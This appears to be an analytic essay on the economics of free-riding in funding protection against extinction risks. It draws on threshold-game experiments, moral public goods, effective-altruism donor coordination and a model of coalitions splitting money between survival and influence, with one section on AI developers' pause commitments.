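Under the weakest-effort rule, a member that does less than the rest lowers its own safety along with everyone else's, so it can't free-ride on their efforts. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

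But the members may want different amounts of safety. Suppose again that one large country values its survival at $2,000bn and ten small ones value theirs at $200bn each, but that each must now run its own safeguards. The risk to all of them is 10% × e^(−m/10), where m is the smallest amount that any country spends, in billions of dollars. A small country stops at $6.9bn. The large one gains nothing by spending more than that, so it stops there too, and the risk stays at 5%. In the earlier case, where the large country could buy safety for everyone, it cut the risk to 0.5%.

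The large country can, however, pay the small countries to do more. Another billion spent by each of the eleven costs $11bn and is worth $40 × e^(−m/10) billion to them together. The best level is therefore m = 10 × ln(40/11), or about $12.9bn each, which cuts the risk to 2.75%. The extra spending costs each small country about $1.5bn more than the country gains from it. The large country could cover that difference for all ten with $15bn and still be $24bn better off. Any one of the ten could hold out for a larger share of that $24bn, because its refusal would spoil the arrangement for everyone.

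Sometimes the weakest party cannot do its part, even if it wants to. Barrett pointed out that polio persisted in trouble spots such as the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and he doubted that the world could still eradicate smallpox if it had to rely on a state without a working government. Offering such a state a fair share of the cost would achieve little, so someone else has to do the work there.

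Few real dangers depend only on the weakest contribution. Suppose twenty laboratories handle a pathogen capable of causing extinction. Nineteen each have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic leak in a year, and the last has a 10% chance, so the combined risk is 11.7%. Making the nineteen careful laboratories perfectly safe would lower the combined risk only to 10%, while bringing the last one up to their present standard would lower it to 2%. The country that hosts the unsafe laboratory can therefore undo most of what the others achieve, even if it is a small coalition.

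### Reaching a known threshold

Suppose a safeguard costs $30bn and is useless until fully funded. A small country that values it at $8bn will give the last $2bn if the others have put in $28bn, because its contribution then secures the safeguard. It will give nothing if the others have put in only $15bn or have covered the whole cost.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) turned this situation into a game. Each player in a group of six received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not given. If it fell short, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had left. The money raised by successful groups went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change,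 according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the game.

| Chance of loss | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each player expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Free-riding isn't needed to explain the failures at 10% risk, because the players did better by failing, at least in money. At 90%, everyone stood to gain five times as much from success as from failure, yet half the groups still missed the target. Each player could hope that someone else would cover the gap.

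Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, used the same game with a 50% chance of loss to study inequality. A computer made the choices for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In the unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round for each of three players and nothing for the other three. When the players in the unequal groups began choosing for themselves, the first three had €28 each and the other three had €40 each. Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal groups. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about one time in six.

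The rich players' behavior is more informative. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would end with €26 and a poor one with €14, the same amount a poor player could expect after giving nothing more. The poor therefore gained from success only if the rich gave more than €2 a round. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich did so early, and by the end rich and poor had each given about €20. In those that failed, the rich gave €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor will not make up for the inaction of the rich.

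Letting players announce their intentions helped, although nobody had to keep their word. With announcements, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment, on group size and messages, in which communication improved results but did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

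Later work casts doubt on the idea that inequality itself is the obstacle. In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in success between groups whose members started with equal or unequal amounts of money. They also list earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, 87% of equal groups and 62% of unequal groups succeeded; in another, 60% and 70% did.

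Their most relevant test for small coalitions varied how much the players stood to lose. Each player began with €40. If the group failed, there was a two-thirds chance of a catastrophe in which three players would lose 60% of their remaining money and the other three would lose 90%. These groups succeeded more often than groups of equal players, and most of the successful ones split the cost evenly, at about €20 each. A player with the lower stake could expect €24 if nobody contributed but kept only €20 after paying an equal share, so self-interest alone favoured refusing. Equal payment was an obvious rule, and it seems to have influenced players more than the difference in stakes.

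### When nobody knows where the threshold is

When the threshold is known, anyone who withholds money suffers for it. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when avoiding the threshold is worth enough.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can remove the incentive to contribute. Suppose that six players have each contributed €20 and have €20 left, which they have a 90% chance of losing if the group falls short. If the threshold is exactly €120, a player who keeps one more euro makes the group fail and can expect €2.10 instead of €20. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €110 and €120, keeping the euro raises the chance of failure by ten percentage points, and the player can expect €19.11, which is still less than €20. If the range is €80 to €120, the chance of failure rises by only 2.5 points.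 The player can then expect €20.53 and is better off keeping the euro, while the other five each lose an expected 45 cents.

In this example, withholding begins to pay once the range is wider than about €19. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived such a dividing line and tested it in the laboratory. They predicted that groups would succeed when the uncertainty was small and fail when it was large, and their results strongly supported this. Uncertainty about the damage need not have the same effect. If the chance of loss were equally likely to be 80% or 100%, it would still average 90%, and a player who cares only about expected money would face the same choice.

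Nobody knows how much spending would make engineered pathogens or powerful AI systems safe. A small coalition can therefore seldom know that its contribution will be decisive, and the range of plausible thresholds is probably wide enough to bring back the ordinary free-rider problem.

A sharp threshold can also prevent cooperation when the target is high. *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) simulated thousands of players who copied successful neighbours, and varied how abruptly the risk fell as a group neared its target. An abrupt fall produced the most cooperation when the target was moderate. When the target required nearly everyone to contribute, an abrupt fall produced no cooperation, because a group that narrowly missed lost as much as one that had never tried. With the same target, a more gradual fall let cooperation spread.

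### Protection that needs a quorum

Some safeguards work only if enough parties take part. An epidemic surveillance network with one member detects little, but once it works, it also protects countries that never joined. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, model this case. Players in small groups can ride free, contribute to an ordinary public good, or contribute and also pay an extra cost k for protection. Each free rider raises the chance of a shared loss L. Once the number of protectors reaches a quorum, protection removes a fraction ω of that chance for everybody. A protector's advantage over an ordinary contributor is

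−k + L × ω × Ψ,

where Ψ is the chance that this player completes the quorum, weighted by the risk the group faces at that moment.

In the paper's main example, groups have five members, the quorum is two, the loss L is 4 and the cost of protecting k is 0.4. If three members free-ride, the chance of the loss is 98.5%. When the safeguard's effectiveness ω is 0.7, a player who joins one existing protector saves an expected 2.76 at an extra cost of 0.4. A player who would be the only protector, or who joins two others, saves nothing. If almost everyone free-rides, a more effective safeguard does not encourage anyone to start protecting, because one protector cannot activate it alone.

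At the same effectiveness, a population that starts with enough protectors can settle into a stable mix of about 45% protectors and 55% free riders, who get the same protection. A population that starts with too few protectors ends with none. Protection must also be more effective to persist when it requires more players to join. It must remove at least 53% of the risk when two of the five must join, and at least 83% when four must.

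The players in this model only copy successful strategies. They cannot talk, make promises or plan, so the model's cautionary result applies best to small coalitions that decide separately. For them, recruiting the first few members together may matter more than improving the technology.

### From forty euros to extinction

The experiments show that people can fail to protect a shared interest even when they know the danger, how much money is needed and what the others have given so far. This suggests that better information alone would not solve the problem. But the players could lose at most €40. People who gamble with €20 may not be willing to gamble with everyone's life, so fear of extinction could produce more cooperation than these games do.

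Other differences suggest that there would be less cooperation outside the experiment. The players could see after each round how much the group had raised, and no one disputed that the threshold existed. They would benefit from success themselves within the hour, whereas much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to people not yet born. A government also decides for millions of citizens, under pressure from industries and voters. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to humanity's chances. The comparisons between treatments are more useful, though with only ten groups in each treatment, small differences are weak evidence.

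### Restraint among AI developers

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the free-rider argument to companies' spending on AI safety. They add that a great power might gain enough from this safety to supply much of it alone, for example by enforcing standards, although powers acting separately could also intensify a race.

The effect of one developer pausing depends on the type of risk. If each of five developers independently adds a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, the total annual risk is 9.6%, and one developer pausing cuts it to 7.8%. If the danger begins when anyone first builds a system of a certain capability, a pause by the leader delays it only until the next developer catches up, and a pause by a developer far behind has no effect. If rivals take more risks because they see a chance to overtake, a pause could increase the danger.

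Anthropic, the American developer of the AI system Claude, used an argument of this kind when it changed its rules on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new policy dropped this pledge. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), Anthropic warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

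People disagree about how firm the original promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant concedes that an early description of such policies did not explicitly mention pausing unilaterally, but thinks it would be strange to read it as a promise that lapses if others don't pause.

Anthropic's argument may be right, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Every developer can say that its rivals would continue, and if all of them say so, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone paused.

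A developer may continue because it doesn't trust its rival to pause, because it is free-riding, or because it thinks the risk is small. Suppose two companies each value survival at 100, and continuing earns a company 5. The risk of extinction is 10% if both continue, 9% if one continues and 2% if neither does. A company that pauses gives up 5. Pausing alone is worth 1 to it, but joining a rival's pause is worth 7, so each company will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. If being the only one to continue earned 10, each would continue while the other paused, free-riding on its rival's caution. Now suppose a company believes all the risks are a tenth as large. Joining a pause is worth only 0.7 to it, so it continues whatever its rival does. It isn't free-riding, because by its own estimate the reduction in risk doesn't justify the forgone earnings.

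A binding rule for both companies would help to distinguish these cases. A company that distrusts its rival or is tempted by the larger prize would accept the rule, since it would gain 8 in safety and give up 5 in profit. A company that thinks the risk is small would refuse. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Their statements are consistent with wanting a common rule, but commit them to little.

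Anthropic's explanation also supports the competing reading. According to Shapero, the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. If disagreement about the risks is the main obstacle, evidence of the danger might persuade the doubters, but sharing the costs of a pause more fairly will not. However, the doubters' interests may influence their views, because a company that profits from continuing has a reason to believe the risk is low.

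## Coalitions formed around moral views

People who want to prevent extinction for the sake of others may still free-ride, because someone who wants the world to be better is just as pleased if another person pays for the improvement. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, Forethought, 2026) traces this idea to the economist Milton Friedman. In a 1962 passage quoted in the paper, Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that its relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it. He thought many people might be willing to give if they knew that everyone else would too.

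### A kingdom where nobody gives

*Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates the problem with an imaginary kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together receive about 90% of all income. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so an extra 1% of income adds the same amount to anyone's welfare. Each noble cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants combined, so they give a single peasant's welfare a millionth of the weight they give their own.

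Suppose there are 1,000 nobles, and a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble gives a peasant's welfare only a millionth of the weight of their own, so giving away a dollar is worth one cent to the noble, and no noble gives. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble. Relieving the peasants' poverty is therefore a moral public good, because every noble wants it but none will pay for it alone.

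Suppose a peasant earns $1,000 a year and a noble earns $10 million. The nobles want the tax to rise until their combined income equals the peasants' combined income. This happens at a rate of 45%, which leaves each noble with $5.5 million and raises each peasant's income to $5,500. Christiano writes that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax to none, but on these numbers they would be almost indifferent between the two, because the second half of the tax would cancel their gain from the first half. He concludes that the argument supports rates of perhaps 30% to 70%, not rates close to 100%.

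To favour a small tax, a noble needs to care at least a tenth as much about all the peasants together as about themselves. To give without a tax, a noble would have to care a hundred times as much about the peasants as about themselves. The second level of concern is a thousand times the first because there are a thousand nobles, and the gap would be far larger in a modern country with millions of taxpayers. Christiano uses this gap to answer the libertarian David Friedman, who argued that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, some kind person will do it without the state. Christiano's reply is that people can all want the hungry fed while each cares too little to pay for it.

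A single noble who received the whole nobility's income would give away the same 45% without any tax, because another dollar would mean very little to someone that rich and there would be no other nobles to leave the giving to. In this kingdom, a large moral coalition gives and small ones hold back, as Olson and Zeckhauser predicted for allies.

Countries can be in the nobles' position too. If the citizens of every rich country cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, Christiano suggests, each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistributed money abroad, while all would prefer an agreement under which everyone sent 50%. (Small countries would send much less than 10%, which does not match the real aid rankings.)

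Christiano counts work against existential risk among the moral public goods that states should fund. Forethought does too, but notes that people also want to survive for their own sake. In an earlier example, 8 billion people each valued a project at $100. If each also valued it at another $50 for the sake of future people, its total value would rise from $800 billion to $1.2 trillion. This concern for future people would make a tax for the project more attractive to voters, but it would barely change what any of them would do alone, and still no individual would buy it.

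### Ten billion people and one shared aim

Forethought, a research organisation, is interested in what people will do if advanced AI makes them immensely rich and they can decide what happens in distant galaxies. Most of what they could get from those decisions would be moral or ideological satisfaction, because they would never visit the places concerned. In Forethought's main model, each person's satisfaction is

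u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is what the person spends on "basics" such as food, shelter and luxuries, which matter less and less as the person gets more of them. The amount y is what the person spends on things that only they value, which the essay calls "self-sims" because they could include simulations of oneself. The total g is what everybody spends on "consensium", an invented name for whatever all people value, such as new civilisations full of flourishing lives. The person values a dollar spent on self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on consensium.

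The world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, and it can divide and use the money in three ways:

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | All the rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each deciding separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler buys basics until another dollar of them adds no more satisfaction than a dollar of self-sims. This happens when 1/(2√x) = 0.025, so the ruler spends x = $400 on basics and everything else on self-sims. Ten billion people who decide separately, with $10,000 each, follow the same reasoning, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

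When all of them coordinate, each dollar a person pays leads to $10 billion of spending on consensium. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to the person, twice as much as a dollar spent on self-sims. A dollar spent on basics must now be worth at least 0.05 instead of 0.025, so each person spends only $100 on basics and the other $9,900 on consensium.

Each person's satisfaction is 260 without coordination and 505 with it. But someone who kept buying self-sims while everyone else paid for consensium would reach 755, so each person is still tempted to free-ride.

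In this model, people's generosity hardly matters once they coordinate. If everybody cared twice as much about consensium, its share of all spending would rise only from 99% to 99.75%. Without coordination, the same change would leave its share at zero. The size of the coalition matters much more, and it needs at least 5 billion members. With 4 billion, a dollar spent on consensium would be worth only 0.02 to the member who spent it, so members would keep buying self-sims.

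That number follows from assuming that people value self-sims 5 billion times as much. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio were a thousand to one and a million people coordinated, each would get a thousand times as much satisfaction from consensium as from spending the same money on themselves.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively conclude that power should be spread widely, under governments that can tax people to pay for shared aims. They doubt that voluntary contracts could fund them instead, but they see some hope in cooperation among people whose decisions are correlated.

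### When spreading power doesn't help

The ruler in the model buys no consensium because the ruler's desire for self-sims never fades. The rich noble in Christiano's kingdom, by contrast, gets less and less from each extra dollar and so begins to give. Forethought defends its assumption by arguing that very rich people would soon satisfy any desires that fade and spend the rest of their money on those that don't, but it also tests other assumptions.

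Suppose both kinds of desire fade, and that each person's satisfaction is √x + 0.1√g, where x is now all private spending. With total resources B, the amount g that goes to the shared aim satisfies

g/(B − g) = (0.1/F)².

For a single ruler, F = 1, and the shared aim gets about 1% of all resources. For a hundred people who decide separately, F = √100 = 10, and the shared aim gets 0.01%. Each of them has less money than the ruler and so is further from satisfying private desires. For a hundred people who coordinate, F = 1/√100 = 0.1, and the shared aim gets 50%. In this case, dividing the ruler's power among people who can't coordinate would leave less for the shared aim.

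Concentrated power can also advance a shared aim better than coordination does. Suppose each person wants one unit of private goods and has no use for more. A ruler who controlled 150 units would keep one and spend 149 on the shared aim. If a hundred people had 1.5 units each, they would spend only 50 on it in total. Coordination wouldn't change this as long as each person valued a unit spent on the shared aim at less than a hundredth of a unit of private goods, because even if all hundred contributed together, each would still want to meet their private needs first.

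The most serious exception is a person who always gives the same fraction of their income, because this looks most like how real donors behave. Forethought observes that people rarely give a much larger share when they learn that some charities are far more effective than they had thought. A person who gives 2% whatever the money achieves will still give 2% under an arrangement that makes each dollar go ten billion times further.

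In a footnote, however, Forethought adds that the people in this version care about their own spending on the shared aim, not the total. The aim is therefore no longer really a public good for them. If they cared about the total, coordination would matter a lot even if their preferences were otherwise similar. For example, a thousand equally rich people who would each give 10% of their income if they all gave together would each give about 0.01% if they acted separately.

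The case for coordination therefore depends on what donors want. Those who mainly want to have done their part will give something without a tax, but will give little more when others join them. Christiano thinks ordinary giving looks rather like this. People who cared only about results would either give nothing, because they value themselves millions of times more than any stranger, or care so much about the world that they would give up their own future to make everyone else's life slightly better. Most people instead give small amounts to help the poor, as they would for a local park, even though their own payment changes almost nothing.

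### The pull of a narrower coalition

People may share a moral aim with the whole world but care more about an aim they share with a smaller group. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a tenth of whom support the same nation. The nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to self-sims, 0.01 if it benefits the nation and 0.0001 if it goes to consensium. For each unit the nationalist contributes, a coalition of all 10 billion people would be worth 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million to them, while a coalition of the 1 billion fellow nationalists would be worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million. The nationalist therefore joins the smaller coalition.

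In general, a person prefers a coalition of S people to one of L people when

S × v(S) > L × v(L),

where v is the value that the person places on a unit of each coalition's aim. For the wider coalition to win here, the nationalist would have to value consensium more than ten times as highly.

If the world consisted of ten such nations, each would pay for its own benefit and nobody would pay for consensium, although it is the only aim all ten share. Everyone would be paying for a shared good, so this would not be free-riding. Everyone would also be more satisfied with the result than if all had joined the worldwide coalition.

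National and global aims conflict less when survival is at stake, because a nation cannot outlast humanity. But a nation that can either build shelters for its own people or help prevent a worldwide catastrophe faces much the same choice as the nationalist.

Coordination needs a shared aim, which may not be a good one. Forethought notes that a large coalition might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. It might also agree to leave huge regions of space empty, even though some outsiders would prefer that its members spend the money on themselves.

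### Sbehmer's argument about neglected causes

The effective altruism movement encourages people to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. Its members often look for neglected causes, on the assumption that the next dollar does less good where others have already spent a lot. Sbehmer (2020), in *Effective altruism and free riding*, argues that this advice leads donors to free-ride. The argument has six premises:

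1. Donors care about how good the world is, and not only about the satisfaction of giving.
2. They disagree, at least a little, about what would make it better.
3. Each donor chooses causes by their own values and ignores how much those causes matter to other donors.
4. As a result, causes that many donors value get too little money, while causes that only one group values get too much.
5. Effective altruists advise donors to look for causes that are important by the donor's own values but receive little money from others.
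6. Causes that many people value tend to receive a lot of money from others, so this advice steers donors away from them.

It follows that a donor who takes the advice leaves other people to pay for causes that the donor also values.

Sbehmer illustrates the fourth premise with two donors who have $1,000 each. One is a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, and the other is an environmentalist. Both value work on climate change, but the utilitarian values AI safety research 50% more than climate work, and the environmentalist values nature conservation 50% more than climate work. Neither places much value on the other's preferred cause.

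If each donor funds their own favourite cause, each gets the equivalent of $1,500 spent on climate change. If both fund climate work, each gets $2,000, or 33% more. But if only one funds climate work, that donor gets $1,000 and the other gets $2,500. Each therefore does better by funding their favourite whatever the other does, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma even though both are giving away all the money they have to spend.

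With a third donor in the same position, cooperation would raise each payoff from $1,500 to $3,000, a gain of 100% rather than the 50% Sbehmer states. Donors can also want opposite things. If one funds a campaign for abortion rights and another funds a campaign against them, the two gifts may cancel out.

Sbehmer's main real-world example is climate change. Many moral views give people a reason to limit it, because it harms the economy, poor people, animals and the environment. Governments and other groups already spend heavily on it, so many effective altruists put their money elsewhere. Sbehmer thinks they are probably free-riding on the people who pay for climate work.

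Sbehmer does not claim that this is irrational or wrong. If everybody else funds their own favourites, a donor who doesn't will achieve less and gain nothing in return. But Sbehmer worries that people with different values, who now cooperate to some extent, for example through governments, could be led to stop by a successful movement. One commenter objected that "the climate change movement" is not a single body that could notice effective altruists' help and return it. Sbehmer replied that the danger is that other people might copy the method and fund causes that effective altruists consider nearly worthless.

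The fifth premise slightly overstates the advice, which Sbehmer draws mainly from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement. A commenter explaining the organisation's position pointed out that it also tells readers to consider how others will respond and to compromise with people who have different values. But the commenter conceded that the organisation treats this as an "advanced" consideration, and that it might have to be the starting point.

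### Large differences make cooperation less valuable

The gain from cooperating depends on how differently donors rate the causes. In Sbehmer's example, each donor rates their favourite cause only 1.5 times as good as the shared one, so cooperation is worthwhile with just two donors. One commenter suggested that effective altruist donors form roughly four schools, and that each might consider its favourite cause ten times as good as the next. If the four schools then pooled their money for a shared cause, each would get the equivalent of four units, compared with ten from acting alone.

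Sbehmer answers that this result depends on every dollar doing as much good as the one before. When returns diminish, donors who value all the causes but rate them differently can nearly always find an agreement that benefits them all, though the gain may be small. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each, returns are logarithmic, and each gives their own favourite cause ten times the weight of a cause they share. Acting separately, they put a total of $95 into the shared cause, while under an agreement they would put in $182. The agreement benefits each donor only as much as a 1.7% increase in both budgets would.

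Sbehmer adds that larger disagreements give donors more reason to fight over what other people support, which may create other gains from cooperation. Still, the 33% in the original example is a poor guide to how much two real groups of donors could gain by agreeing to fund a shared cause.

### Is work on existential risk an exception?

In another reply, a commenter agreed that donors should take everyone's values into account but denied that this counts against work on existential risk. The commenter proposed asking how the world would divide its efforts if people could make every beneficial agreement, then funding whatever falls furthest short of that. Most people don't want to die and have some concern for later generations, but existing institutions spend little on preventing extinction. On this view, a donor who pays for such work helps supply a neglected public good.

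As evidence, the commenter valued an American life at $5 million, half the figure in Jones's model. At that value, Americans alone should be willing to pay about $1.5 trillion to lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. But the commenter also reported that MacAskill took this kind of calculation as a sign that the risk may be smaller, or harder to reduce, than supporters of safety spending believe, since people have not already paid to reduce it.

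Sbehmer doubted that reducing existential risk is as widely valued as the reply assumes. Effective altruists have unusual values, and it would be a convenient coincidence if the causes they chose by those values also best served everyone's values. The $1.5 trillion figure doesn't fully answer this doubt, because it is extrapolated from the price people put on avoiding other risks of death. It suggests that people should value protection from extinction, but nobody asked them whether they would pay for a particular programme.

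Low spending on a cause could mean that few people care about it or that many are waiting for others to pay. A better test is whether people would accept a tax on everyone to fund the work, as Christiano's nobles would. For a project that costs $20 billion, the tax would come to $2.50 for each of the world's 8 billion people. If most of them would agree to it, a donor who pays for the project is funding something that others want but haven't paid for. If they would rather spend the $2.50 on climate change, the donor is funding a personal priority and leaving others to fund the shared one.

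People who share the same values can use neglectedness to divide up the work. If ten donors all care equally about pandemics and asteroids, and nine have given to pandemic research, the tenth may do the most good for all of them by funding the search for asteroids. Another reader of the essay had thought of neglectedness as an easy way to coordinate like this, and noted that Sbehmer imagined a world of people with very different values. In practice, people's values fall somewhere between these two cases.

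### Whether future people can be partners

The first commenter also thought it odd to call people uncooperative when they are trying to help future generations. They are cooperating with people who don't exist yet, even if those people can't offer anything in return. If we count everyone who will ever live, protection from extinction is probably the most widely valued cause.

Sbehmer uses a narrower idea of cooperation, in which an agreement produces gains because each party controls resources that it can use differently in exchange for something. Future people and animals control no resources, so their interests affect the agreement only through people alive today who care about them. The commenter answered that leaving out future generations would make the project less interesting, because their neglect is probably the most important consideration in choosing a cause.

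In Sbehmer's framework, an agreement need not harm future people. Another participant pointed out that a true agreement leaves every party better off by its own values, including donors who care mostly about the distant future. Such donors would sign only if they expected the agreement to do more for future generations than they could do alone. But this holds only if the other parties keep the agreement. In the two-donor example, a utilitarian who switches to climate work while the environmentalist keeps funding conservation ends up with $1,000 instead of $1,500.

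## Spending on survival or on a larger share of the future

Many people who want humanity to survive also want future people to live in a particular way, for example under a certain religion or with more concern for animals. They can spend money to promote that way of life by winning converts, founding institutions or acquiring power. This gives a small coalition a second reason not to pay for survival. It may advance its own values more by spending its money on gaining influence over the future and leaving others to prevent extinction.

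In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) thought that changing a society's long-term values in order to eventually affect how it uses its resources was unlikely to be a reasonable goal. It seemed far-fetched to him, but his main objection was that success would not be particularly desirable. He was answering an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, which argued that a group with unusual values usually achieves more by spreading those values than by preventing extinction.

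### Bob's two percentages

The essay's main character is Bob, a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people would find such a future pointless or even horrifying. Suppose N people compete to shape the future, U of them share Bob's view, and humanity has a chance P of colonising space. If each competitor is equally likely to decide the outcome, and a future without utilitronium is worthless to Bob, then the future is worth P × U/N to him.

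Bob should increase whichever of P or U he can raise by the larger percentage. The author guesses that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, but could plausibly increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 1%, 5% or 10%. The second task is easier only because there are so few supporters now. If there were already 50 million, the organisation might win another 50,000, an increase of only 0.1%.

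The comparison changes if Bob sees some value in other people's futures. Suppose one competitor in 100,000 supports utilitronium, and Bob values an ordinary future at a ten-thousandth of a utilitronium one. A 1% increase in the chance of survival is then worth eleven times as much to him as a 1% increase in supporters. The author still favours advocacy in this case, because a group of 5,000 people can very easily grow by a large percentage.

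None of these percentages comes from data. The author calls the numbers "hand-wavy" and adds that U/N should be the fraction of supporters in the far future, which may drop again after a successful campaign.

Reducing Suffering now includes a note in which the author disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. Christiano's reply had persuaded the author that compromise was more valuable than the essay suggested. The author still approves of arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they care about, but thinks purely self-promotional advocacy wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

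### A model with several coalitions

The following model is an illustration of what happens when several coalitions face Bob's choice at once. Let X be the total that all coalitions spend on survival, and S(X) the resulting chance that humanity survives. A coalition spends y on influence, and all of them together spend Y. If humanity survives, each coalition controls a share of the future equal to its share of the spending on influence. The coalition's payoff is therefore

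S(X) × y/Y.

Let s stand for the coalition's share, y/Y, and S′ for the increase in the chance of survival that one more unit of money would buy. If the coalition spends that unit on survival, it gains S′ × s. If it spends the unit on influence, its share rises by (1 − s)/Y, which is worth S × (1 − s)/Y. It therefore pays for survival only if

S′/S ≥ (1 − s)/(sY).

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of survival, and the right side is the proportional increase in the coalition's share, so each coalition makes the same comparison as Bob. The left side is the same for every coalition, but the right side rises without limit as s shrinks. If coalitions have spent 100 units in the contest for influence, one more unit nearly doubles the share of a coalition that has spent 1 of them, but raises the share of a coalition that has spent 50 by only about 1%.

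Caring more about the distant future doesn't change this choice. If a coalition comes to value the future ten times as highly, the value it places on survival and the value it places on influence both grow tenfold. The coalition may spend less on private consumption, but it will divide the money this frees between survival and influence as before. Caring more about the long term can even increase the danger if competing for influence is itself dangerous. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared totalitarian rule that might last indefinitely.

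Now suppose that a large coalition has a budget of 80, a small one has 20, and

S = X/(X + 20).

The large coalition does best by putting 40 into survival and 40 into influence, while the small one puts all 20 into influence. With this split, another unit spent on survival raises the chance of survival by 1/120 of its current level. Another unit spent on influence would raise the large coalition's share by the same proportion, so the large coalition gains nothing by moving money either way. For the small coalition, another unit spent on influence is worth four times as much as one spent on survival.

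Humanity then has a 2/3 chance of surviving. The small coalition has a fifth of the money and spends none of it on survival, but it ends up with a third of the future. The two coalitions spend the other 60 units on influence, which only affects how the future is divided between them.

### The paradox of power

The same thing happens with other budgets. In each row of this table, the two coalitions have 100 units between them.

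| Small coalition's budget | It spends on survival | The large one spends on survival | Chance of survival | Small coalition's share of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 79.6 | 80% | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 51.7 | 72% | 21% |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 67% | 33% |
| 40 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 59% | 50% |
| 50 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 59% | 50% |

The small coalition pays for survival only when it has more than about 35% of the money. Above that share, the two sides spend equal amounts on influence and divide the future equally, even if one is richer.

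Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, found the same tendency in power struggles. Poorer contenders often improve their position because they have reason to invest relatively more in the conflict. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, explain that the players in Hirshleifer's model divide their budgets between production and conflict. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Durham and colleagues (1998) that supports his result.

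Hirshleifer added an exception for conflicts decisive enough that a modest advantage in spending brings a large advantage in the outcome. In these conflicts, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one. In the model above, a coalition that spends twice as much on influence as another gets twice the share. If it got four times the share instead, the small coalition with a budget of 20 would still put everything into influence, but it would end up with only about 19% of the future, slightly less than its share of the money.

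The paradox may also depend on who is fighting. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models a group whose members fight each other over resources while the group is in conflict with outsiders. In the model, the paradox holds for the internal conflict but not for the external one. If that is right, a small faction within a country or movement may gain on its rivals in this way, but a small state facing a powerful one may not.

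The chance of survival in the table is highest when the small coalition is tiny, but only because there is also a large coalition that spends on survival. If a hundred coalitions had one unit each, they would together spend less than one unit on survival, and humanity's chance of surviving would be about 5%.

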